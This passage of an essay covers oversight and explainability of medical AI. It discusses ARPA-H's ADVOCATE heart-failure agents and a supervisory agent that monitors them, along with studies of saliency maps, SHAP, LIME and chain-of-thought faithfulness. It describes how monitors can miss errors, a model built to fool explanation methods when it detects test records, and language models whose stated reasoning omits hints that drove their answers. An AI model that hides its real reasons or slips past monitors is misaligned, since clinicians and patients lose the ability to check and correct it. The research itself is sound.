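Agreement with clinicians can also mislead. If 20 of 1,000 messages contain dangerous advice, an AI judge that approves all 1,000 agrees with careful doctors 98% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. A secondary AI that only writes arguments for a recommendation doesn't check it.

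### The ADVOCATE programme

The US government is funding an attempt to put the argument into practice. In September 2026 ARPA-H named the teams for ADVOCATE, its four-year, $62.7 million programme to develop AI agents for patients with heart failure. The agency committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. It wants the agents to look after patients between visits, partly because nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

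Heart failure suits such an agent because treatment involves many small adjustments. Atman Health (2026), one of the companies in the programme, explains that doctors introduce four classes of drug and raise the doses over months, checking kidney function, blood pressure and other results at each step. In major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four classes.

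Three companies are building agents that deal with patients directly. Atman uses a language model to read records and talk to patients, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria makes the decisions and saves the logic behind each one. Updoc also separates conversation from decisions, and its clinician-written rules check every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. Tempus, whose award is worth up to $9.5 million, is extending its patient app to watch for changes in a patient's health and analyse them more deeply.

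Atman and Updoc have made part of the process readable, but their rules can still give the wrong answer if the language model misrecords a symptom.

ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), describes a separate supervisory agent that is supposed to catch such errors. It will monitor what patients enter and what the clinical agent does, and estimate how urgent the case is, how uncertain the clinical agent's reasoning is, and how risky it would be to act or to do nothing. It will then either allow the action or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning gets worse, the supervisory agent has to trigger a hard stop and put the clinical agent into a safe mode.

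The companies must let the supervisory agent track their agents' outputs continuously and control them. ARPA-H says the overall goal is to stop relying on clinicians to approve outputs before treatment. It also wants the supervisory agent to work for other diseases and with other companies' systems.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said that autonomous heart care without clear oversight by doctors "raises serious concerns about patient safety". Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports his statement and an interview with the cardiologist Haider Warraich, who manages the ARPA-H programme. Warraich expects the supervisory agent to be the harder of the programme's two agents to build, but ARPA-H chose only one team for it, at Stanford University, so the programme has no alternative if that team's design fails.

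Stanford plans three stages of checks, each using more computing power than the last: a filter for outliers, a screen based on rules, and a "deep-research auditing agent" that gives a rationale for each claim. Suppose the clinical agent wants to raise a patient's dose of spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The filter could stop a dose ten times the usual size, and the rules could stop an ordinary dose if the patient's potassium were already too high. If the case were still doubtful, the auditing agent, which would be a monitor despite its name, could check each claim behind the proposal, such as that the patient's kidney function is stable, and record its findings for a nurse to inspect.

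The stages save money because most proposals never need the expensive check. But an ordinary dose based on a wrongly recorded symptom isn't an outlier and doesn't break any rules, so it might never reach the auditing agent. Stanford could reduce that risk by also sending the agent a random sample of cases that look normal.

Even if the clinical agents met ARPA-H's limits on serious errors, which are below 5% in the first phase and below 3% in the second, the supervisory agent would still have errors to catch. At the 3% limit, an agent that made 1,000 decisions would make 30 serious errors. If the supervisory agent caught 80% of these and wrongly stopped 10% of the sound decisions, it would send 121 cases to clinicians, 24 of them with a serious error. Clinicians would review about an eighth of the decisions, and six serious errors would still reach patients.

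The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the systems independently. Under the call for proposals, a first round of tests starts in month 9 and uses synthetic patients. A second round starts in month 21 and compares the agents with cardiologists. ARPA-H can drop teams after each round. The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts, or by about September 2028.

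The large randomised studies, at health systems working with Duke University and Kaiser Permanente, come after that. The FDA will therefore receive the applications before anyone knows their results, although Tempus plans its own earlier study at several centres.

The randomised studies will compare the clinical agent with usual care on outcomes such as hospital admissions and deaths. The supervisory agent will also be running, so a good result would be evidence for the two agents together. ARPA-H also plans to assess how well the supervisory agent tracks the clinical agent. Researchers could test this by planting errors in simulated cases and counting how many the supervisory agent stops. In real cases, an error that both agents miss may go unnoticed.

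The programme is too new to have results. In Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*, Manesh Patel, the technical lead of Duke's project, says AI is reshaping medicine with "great promise but little proof". On 10 November Atman Health (2026) announced an advisory board that includes Robert Califf, who twice led the FDA. The company still intends to apply within the 24 months, through the FDA's De Novo route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

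### The second opinion and the defibrillator

An AI monitor is like a second opinion. If a surgeon recommends an operation, the patient can ask another surgeon, who takes a new history, examines the patient again and may disagree. Doctors who reason separately are less likely to make the same mistake, which is why two radiologists read each mammogram in standard Swedish screening.

A monitor that reads only the first agent's notes can't ask the patient whether she has started sleeping upright, as the second surgeon can, and it inherits any mistake in the notes however well it reasons. ADVOCATE's supervisory agent should do better because it will also see what patients enter. But if two systems share an underlying language model or the same training records, the second may repeat the first's mistakes instead of giving an independent opinion.

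Patients also seek second opinions on a few important decisions and weigh both doctors' reasons themselves. A supervisory agent would check thousands of small decisions, and the patient might never learn that it had disagreed with one.

In *Beyond Terminator Narratives* (2026), the cardiologist Shreyas Modi prefers a different precedent for clinical agents, the implanted defibrillator, which monitors the heart's rhythm and treats a dangerous one automatically. The device can misread a rhythm, but doctors accepted it because it acts within explicit limits. They program which rhythms it should respond to and arrange the treatments in tiers. They can also override it and check its record of what it did. Modi thinks AI agents need similar limits, a clear division of responsibility, and continuous monitoring after release, especially when nobody can interpret how they reach decisions.

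A defibrillator has a much narrower job than a heart-failure agent. It responds to the heart's rhythm with a handful of possible treatments, so a doctor can set its limits in beats per minute. There is no similar number for judging when an agent's conversation about swollen ankles has gone wrong. The defibrillator's record also shows within seconds whether a shock restored the rhythm, while a bad dose change may not show up until a blood test days later.

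Doctors can also read the criteria they program into a defibrillator, and they don't rely on an opaque system to supervise it. The device is therefore a good precedent for the explicit rules in Atman's and Updoc's designs, but a much weaker one for letting Stanford's auditing agent decide which treatments need no clinician review.

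## Whether explanations made after the fact match the model

Most arguments for giving doctors and patients reasons assume that someone can find out why a black box produced its output. The explanation usually has to come from a separate method or from a language model's own description of its reasoning. Rudin argues that any such explanation must differ from the model somewhere, but this doesn't establish how large the differences are or whether a rough explanation is still useful. Researchers have been testing the main methods since 2018.

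### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

The simplest saliency map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. For each pixel of an X-ray, software calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest effects.

Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works on larger areas. By its last layers, a convolutional network has turned the X-ray into a stack of coarse grids, each of which records where a learned pattern appears. One grid might respond to hazy patches and another to sharp edges. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight, which is the average effect on the score of strengthening that pattern, and adds up the weighted grids:

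heat at a location = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + …

A₁ is the strength of the first pattern at that location, and w₁ is its weight. If haze has a strength of 3 and a weight of 2, and edges have a strength of 1 and a weight of −1, the heat is 5. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero and stretches the resulting map over the X-ray.

LIME doesn't need access to the network's internals. Suppose a sepsis model gives a patient a risk of 40%. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of her record, some with a different lactate level and some with a different age, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model g to the results by minimising

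the sum over all copies of closeness × (f(copy) − g(copy))²

where f is the black box and closeness is higher for copies that resemble the original record. Usually g can use only a few inputs, and its coefficients are the explanation. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches and greys out random sets of them.

The linear model only has to imitate the black box near one patient, and its coefficients depend on how the designer defines "near". It is fitted to randomly altered copies of the patient's data, so two runs can rank the inputs differently.

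SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's gains among its members. It starts from a baseline, normally the model's average prediction, and measures how the prediction changes as it adds the patient's findings one at a time. A finding's effect can depend on the order, so SHAP averages the effect over every possible order.

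In an invented example, a model predicts a 10% risk of sepsis for patients with neither high lactate nor old age, 20% with high lactate alone, 15% with old age alone and 40% with both. If the baseline is 10%, SHAP divides 30 percentage points between the two factors for an old patient with high lactate.

| Order | Credit to lactate | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 10 points (10% to 20%) | 20 points (20% to 40%) |
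| Age first | 25 points (15% to 40%) | 5 points (10% to 15%) |
| Average | 17.5 points | 12.5 points |

The SHAP credits correctly add up to 30 points, but they don't show that the two findings interact. Lactate alone adds 10 points and age alone adds 5, so without an interaction the patient's risk would be 25%. The other 15 points arise only when both findings are present, and SHAP splits them equally between the two.

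A different model could produce the same credits. Suppose it predicts 27.5% for high lactate alone and 22.5% for old age alone, with the same 10% and 40% for neither and both. Lactate and age don't interact in this model, yet SHAP again gives lactate 17.5 points and age 12.5. If the patient's lactate returned to normal, the first model's prediction would fall by 25 points and the second's by 17.5. A doctor couldn't tell from the usual SHAP chart which drop to expect, although some versions of SHAP can report interactions separately.

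A model with 25 inputs has more than 33 million combinations of present and absent findings. SHAP therefore estimates the credits from a sample of combinations, or uses a faster calculation designed for one kind of model, such as boosted trees. It also has to define "absent", because most models can't run without a value for every input. A common solution is to fill in values from other patients, which can create records that no real patient would have.

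### The early tests

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for saliency maps. They reasoned that if a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. In one check they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output. In another they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could learn nothing useful about what the images showed.

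Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method that produces crisp outlines, did not. They barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's higher layers, because the method largely traced edges in the picture. A doctor could have taken such an outline as a sign that the network relied on fine detail in the lungs, even if it had learned nothing about lungs.

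Passing these checks shows only that a map depends on the network, which can be true even if the map isn't faithful.

Adriel Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested whether saliency maps highlight the right part of a chest X-ray. They compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located the findings significantly less accurately than a separate group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

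A comparison with radiologists can't show whether the fault lies in the map or the network. If the map misses the pneumonia, it may have misdescribed the network, or it may have correctly shown that the network relied on a shortcut elsewhere in the image.

In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a developer could deliberately make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations. Both methods run the model on artificial records, which often look different from real ones. A developer could build a sepsis model that uses insurance status for real patients but switches to blood pressure whenever a record looks artificial. The explanation would then show only blood pressure.

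Few developers are likely to do this, but the attack exposes a general weakness. Explanations can depend on how a model treats patients who don't exist, and nobody has validated the model on such patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that SHAP has this weakness and recommend keeping unrealistic records out of its calculations. They add that every technology can fail, and that people can still use it if they know how.

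Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that popular explanation methods often disagreed about the same output, and that data scientists tended to choose between them by improvised rules. When two explanations disagree, at least one is incomplete or wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, and no one has a record of the black box's true reasons to check them against.

### What newer tests of saliency maps found

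A deletion test measures faithfulness more directly. Researchers remove parts of an image, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and record the model's confidence after each removal. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop quickly.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran this test on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and calculates how much each should influence the others. The researchers removed patches by either painting them black or making the network ignore them. The table shows the network's average confidence over the whole test, so lower figures are better.

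| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Patches ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When the researchers painted patches black, the best maps barely beat a random order. They suspect the blackened scans looked so unlike the training images that the network's confidence fell sharply whichever patches were blackened first. When the network ignored the patches instead, the maps clearly beat a random order.

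A company could therefore make a method look useless or quite good by choosing how to delete the patches. How precisely a method appears to highlight a lesion is also a poor guide to its faithfulness. Grad-CAM highlighted a malignant lesion more vaguely than the other class-specific methods but was among the most faithful in the test. The study used only 116 test scans and a network that was right 57% of the time, so the ranking of methods may not hold for a better network.

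In a much larger study, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether saliency maps can warn that an output is wrong. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH, then ran both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, which gave 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms, so a warning would have been useful.

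Grad-CAM again located findings less well than radiologists. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point on its map fell inside the correct area 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's maps correctly located an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the NIH, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time in Hanoi.

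The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest instead of the background. If plausible maps go with correct outputs, the false alarms should have had less concentrated maps. At the NIH, this measure was close to useless for telling the convolutional network's correct flags from its false ones, with an AUROC of 0.484. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score exceeded the alert threshold, had an AUROC of 0.646.

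In Hanoi, the maps were somewhat useful for identifying false flags, but less useful than confidence. Of the convolutional network's flags there, 56.6% were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would have reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting flags by their maps gave a slightly worse result than keeping every flag. Adding the maps to a method that already used confidence did not meaningfully improve error detection at any hospital.

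Yet Grad-CAM passed Adebayo's randomisation check on both networks. Chapagai and colleagues explain how a map can depend on the network without revealing its mistakes. The convolutional network calculates its score by averaging evidence across the image, and this kind of map shows the same evidence by location. The map therefore can't be used as an independent check on the score, and a faithful map may look just as convincing when the decision is wrong.

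The study reduced each heat map to one number. A radiologist might notice something the number doesn't capture, such as highlighting on a rib instead of the lung, but whether clinicians do notice such things is a separate question.

The study also found that agreement between methods depended on the network. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which maps were concentrated on the chest, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, while LIME often disagreed with both. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, but Grad-CAM differed from both. A hospital that chose its explanation method from published results on one network could therefore be using a method that disagrees with the others on a different network.

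These problems may be less serious for patient records than for images. Cinà and colleagues point out that inputs such as glucose and body mass index have a clear meaning, unlike a highlighted patch of pixels. A doctor can judge whether it makes sense for these inputs to affect the prediction, but she can't tell whether the explanation method has estimated their influence correctly.

### Reasons that language models give in words

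A language model can write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Many newer models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter response for the user. The companies behind the most capable models usually withhold the full chain of thought, so a doctor sees only the response.

A model's chain-of-thought text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim depended on the text revealing how the model worked. Barez, Wu and colleagues consider stated reasoning faithful only if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, though it doesn't have to mention every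 calculation.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often picked that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations argued for the chosen answer and never mentioned its position.

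*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The answer's position no longer had much effect. But when the researchers added a hint naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did, though the software that searched for mentions could have missed subtle ones.

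The researchers also asked each model to support every reasoning step with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, which suggests that most of the quoted evidence wasn't decisive. But exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model that used all of them could still reach the answer after losing one, as a doctor could.

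*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the facts that changed a model's answers with the facts that its explanations cited. GPT-3.5 had a moderate faithfulness score of 0.50 on medical exam questions, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, but the plausible range was 0.18 to 0.77. GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27, but these scores came from a single example question, which is far too little to rank the models.

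Hints are an artificial test, but medical records also contain misleading statements. Doctors sometimes copy an old misdiagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad imitated this in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) by adding one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer or asserted that the answer was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model mentioned the added sentence.

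| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response didn't mention the invented evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response didn't mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

(R1-14B is a small version of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. Anyone can download it or gpt-oss-120b.)

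All three models followed the assertion more often than the invented evidence and mentioned it less often. A response that doesn't mention one of these isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the model may have ignored it. But GPT-5.4 had adopted the wrong answer in 61% of its responses that didn't mention the assertion, compared with only 2% of those that didn't mention the invented evidence.

The reasoning traces were much more informative than the responses. The two downloadable models left out the misleading sentence in only 2% to 19% of their traces. GPT-5.4's trace is not public, so the researchers couldn't check whether it disclosed more than the response.

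Linzmayer and Elhadad also studied 40 traces in which R1-14B had adopted the wrong answer suggested by a misleading sentence without mentioning that sentence. They cut each trace off at several points, added the remaining opening to the original question, without the misleading sentence, and let the model finish it 30 times. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% after about a third of the trace when the misleading sentence had contained invented evidence, and after nearly three-quarters when it had only asserted the answer. The reasoning text therefore seems to have carried the sentence's influence without mentioning it. These traces came from the weakest of the three models, and the researchers had no normal traces for comparison.

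Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, found that models' reasoning seemed to have little influence on their answers. They changed clinically meaningful details in exam questions, such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer. In 72.9% of cases across 11 downloadable models, neither the reasoning nor the answer responded to such changes.

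That figure probably overstates the problem. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change it. A doctor might also leave the patient's edited age out of her reasoning if it made no difference to the diagnosis.

Two other results support the researchers' conclusion better. When they deleted or altered steps in the models' reasoning and let the models continue, accuracy barely changed, though the models could still reread the question. Asking nine of the models to reason step by step also didn't make them more accurate, in the median case, than asking for the answer directly. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They consider this a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, because decorative reasoning could still fairly describe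 what does drive the answer.

The two studies' results may differ partly because their models needed different amounts of reasoning. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025), a commentary without new data, distinguishes reasoning a model needs to solve a problem from reasoning it has only learned to display. Most of Xu's models apparently didn't need to reason to answer the exam questions. On a harder case, a model might need the reasoning it writes out to reach its answer, which would make that text better evidence of how it got there.

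All these experiments used multiple-choice questions, so they reveal little about how faithfully an agent that has talked to a heart patient for six weeks would explain a change of dose. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in current evaluations and says grading the text alone cannot close it. A model's reasoning can be complete and medically correct without having caused its answer, so researchers have to test faithfulness by changing something and observing the effect.

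Some stated reasons are useful even if they don't show how the model reached its recommendation. Zohny's *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* discusses AMIE, a Google system that writes care plans and cites clinical guidelines for its recommendations. Zohny accepts that AMIE's step-by-step reasoning may be a justification it composed afterwards. But a doctor can still open the guideline and check whether it supports the plan. This check is only as good as the guidelines, which can be out of date or fail to cover an unusual patient.

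### Reading a network's internal features

Researchers can also look for reasons inside the network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using an internal feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When researchers asked how it had reached the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Researchers found the other method only by analysing the network's internals.

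The main difficulty is that a single number inside a network rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the ideas. It takes the internal state x, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, and each f is how strongly the corresponding feature is active. There are many more features than entries in x, but training forces nearly every f to be zero for any given input. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "fluid around the lung".

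Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to medical models. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses one to examine why MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, sometimes changes its answer when someone rewords a question. The autoencoder had about 16,000 features, of which around 77 were active for each word or part of a word. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied the method to MedCLIP, the chest X-ray model that Pedersen and colleagues had suspected of using shortcuts, and found the new features easier to interpret than MedCLIP's original ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports features that match parts of the anatomy in models trained on unlabelled scans.

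This does not yet explain a diagnosis. A network can represent fluid around the lung or the identity of the hospital without using either for the diagnosis, so researchers have to switch the feature off and see whether the diagnosis changes. The features' names can also be wrong, and in *MedSAE* another AI model, MedGemma, suggested them. The method needs access to the network's internal state, so a hospital can't apply it to a model that it can use only through a company's servers.

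### What an approximation can still do

In their 2025 defence of post-hoc explanations, Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations only approximate the model. They argue that an approximation can still give a doctor functional understanding, meaning that she can predict how changing the inputs would change the output. They note, as Holm does with the example of the ideal gas law, that scientists often learn from models they know to be false.

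That is a good reply to anyone who rejects an explanation just because it is imperfect. But it has the same weakness as Holm's comparison, because doctors rarely know where the approximation fails. In the sepsis example, the same SHAP chart fitted two models that would respond differently to a normal lactate result. To see how the model's output would change, a doctor would do better to enter the new lactate value and rerun the model.

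Researchers can test functional understanding by using an explanation to predict what the model will do with an altered patient record, then comparing the prediction with the model's actual output. An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of the changes doctors care about is useful even if it omits most of the model's computation.

Hatherley and colleagues concede to critics that post-hoc explanations can't reliably detect when a model depends on a spurious pattern, can be biased themselves, can lead people to rely on a model too much, and can't show that an output is correct. They reply that human explanations have similar faults and that developers can reduce the risks, for instance by combining several explanations. Combining them may reduce random errors, but if methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM disagree, the average of their explanations could be wrong about both the model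 and the patient.

Explanations made after the fact still have uses, mostly supporting ones, that don't require them to prove that a particular output is right. They can suggest what to investigate, as the saliency maps did in the hip-fracture audit. Cinà and colleagues add that developers could use them to reject an implausible model before paying for a clinical trial. A doctor could also use them to help justify relying on a system, alongside what Hatherley and colleagues call institutional explanations. These cover who designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users.

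The defence is weakest when an explanation guides what a doctor does next. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a manager who rejects a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money won't change his mind. Similarly, if a system advises against a drug and cites the patient's poor kidney function, her doctor will expect the advice to change once her kidneys recover, but it will stay the same if it actually depended on her age.

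## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Even an explanation that exactly matches the model protects a patient only if it helps her doctor tell right outputs from wrong ones. Lim and colleagues hope that doctors who can assess a system's reasons will be less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of clinicians the same outputs, with explanations for only one group, and counting how many right and wrong outputs each group follows.

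### Why more trust is not enough

A useful explanation leads doctors to accept more of an AI system's correct outputs and reject more of its wrong ones. An explanation that only makes them trust the system more can look useful in a study and still be dangerous. In the invented example below, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer is left with the right one.

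| Explanation | Correct outputs she follows | Wrong outputs she follows | Her right decisions if the AI is right 80 times | Her right decisions if the AI is right 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 74 | 62 |
| Only raises trust | 90% | 75% | 77 | 51 |
| Helps her tell right from wrong | 90% | 25% | 87 | 81 |

If the AI is right 80 times, extra trust raises the doctor's score from 74 to 77. But she also follows 15 wrong outputs instead of 10, and the hospital could have got the same result by telling her to agree with the AI more often. If the AI gets much worse, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner, she makes 11 fewer right decisions because of the extra trust.

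Many studies can't distinguish these two kinds of explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but the advice in the study was always correct, so agreeing with it blindly would have given perfect accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rates only 8 of 51 studies as low risk of bias. One of the eight compared how well 118 people who weren't medical experts understood, trusted and liked three kinds of explanation. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who said they trusted explanations from Grad-CAM.

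### A test with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a better test, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to assess nine cases each of acute respiratory failure, using the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

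The first two cases came without AI, to measure the clinicians' usual accuracy. The next six came with an AI model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, the last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Three of the six AI cases used a standard model, and the other three used models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* explains that this model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood such a map had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

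| Predictions | Change from the usual accuracy of 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it. Heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, but this could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The interval also includes a worthwhile benefit, so heat maps may still help against biased models. But the study shows that a hospital can't count on them, because clinicians who saw the maps still did much worse than they had without AI.

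Jabbour said the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. In this case, the clinician had to notice that the colours were on the bones, realise that bone density shows age, and conclude that the model had no good evidence of pneumonia.

### Where heat maps raised accuracy

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). They asked 113 US radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. All the radiologists saw the same AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% without heat maps and 83.8% with them, a gain of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

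Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. Based on the study's figures, radiologists without heat maps reported a lesion on about 32% of the clear X-rays, compared with about 23% for those with heat maps.

The heat maps made radiologists follow correct outputs more often, 82.1% of the time instead of 72.4%. But radiologists who saw the maps overruled only 50.8% of the wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for those who didn't. We would expect both changes if the maps only raised trust in the AI. Accuracy still rose because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 images. On average, a radiologist with heat maps gained about four right answers by following correct outputs more often, and lost about a third of an answer by following wrong ones more often. The test included only five wrong outputs, so the drop in overruling may be due to chance, but the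 result doesn't support the idea that the maps helped radiologists catch errors.

Hatherley and colleagues use this study to defend post-hoc explanations. They quote its statement that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this is true only of the study's other experiment, in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in circuit boards. With heat maps, they overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% without, and their balanced accuracy was 96.3% instead of 88.6%.

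The factory workers had an advantage over the radiologists. They saw a picture of a faultless product next to each one they inspected, and the heat map marked where the inspected product seemed to differ from normal. A worker could compare the marked component with the picture to see whether anything was wrong. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the suspected lesion.

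### What could account for the different results

The systematic review of medical imaging also describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction and finally with a saliency map as well. The AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

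| | Hospital clinicians | Radiologists | Factory workers | Neurosurgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 457 | 113 | 48 | 35 |
| Task | Judge three possible causes of respiratory failure | Find lung lesions | Find faulty circuit boards | Read brain MRI scans |
| Explanation | Heat map on the X-ray | Heat map on the X-ray | Map of differences from a normal product | Saliency map |
| Gain from adding the explanation | 1.5 points with the standard model, 2.3 with biased ones | 4.7 points | 7.7 points | 0.8 points |

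Senoner and colleagues suggest that the clinicians in Jabbour's study gained less because they also saw biased predictions, which may have reduced their trust in the AI. That could explain the small gain with the standard model, but not why heat maps helped so little with the biased models, since distrustful clinicians should have rejected more of those models' predictions.

The difference in task is a more convincing explanation. A lesion is in one place, so a heat map shows a radiologist where to look, and she can decide whether a lesion is there. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud the same part of a lung, so a map that highlights the cloudy area doesn't help a clinician choose between them.

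Expertise may also matter, since radiologists read X-rays all day and most hospital clinicians don't. But it can't be enough by itself, because the neurosurgeons were also specialists and gained almost nothing from saliency maps.

The results also depend on how often the AI is right. If it is right nine times out of ten, any explanation that encourages agreement will raise accuracy. Senoner and colleagues did not test a deliberately biased model, so their results don't show what heat maps would do in a hospital whose AI had started to fail.

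*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) is a scoping review of 87 studies that compared people working alone with people working with AI. Of these studies, 76 reported positive results, but the review found both positive and negative effects from explanations and from telling users how uncertain the AI was.

### Automation bias in experienced doctors

Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the radiologists would find the system credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

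| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
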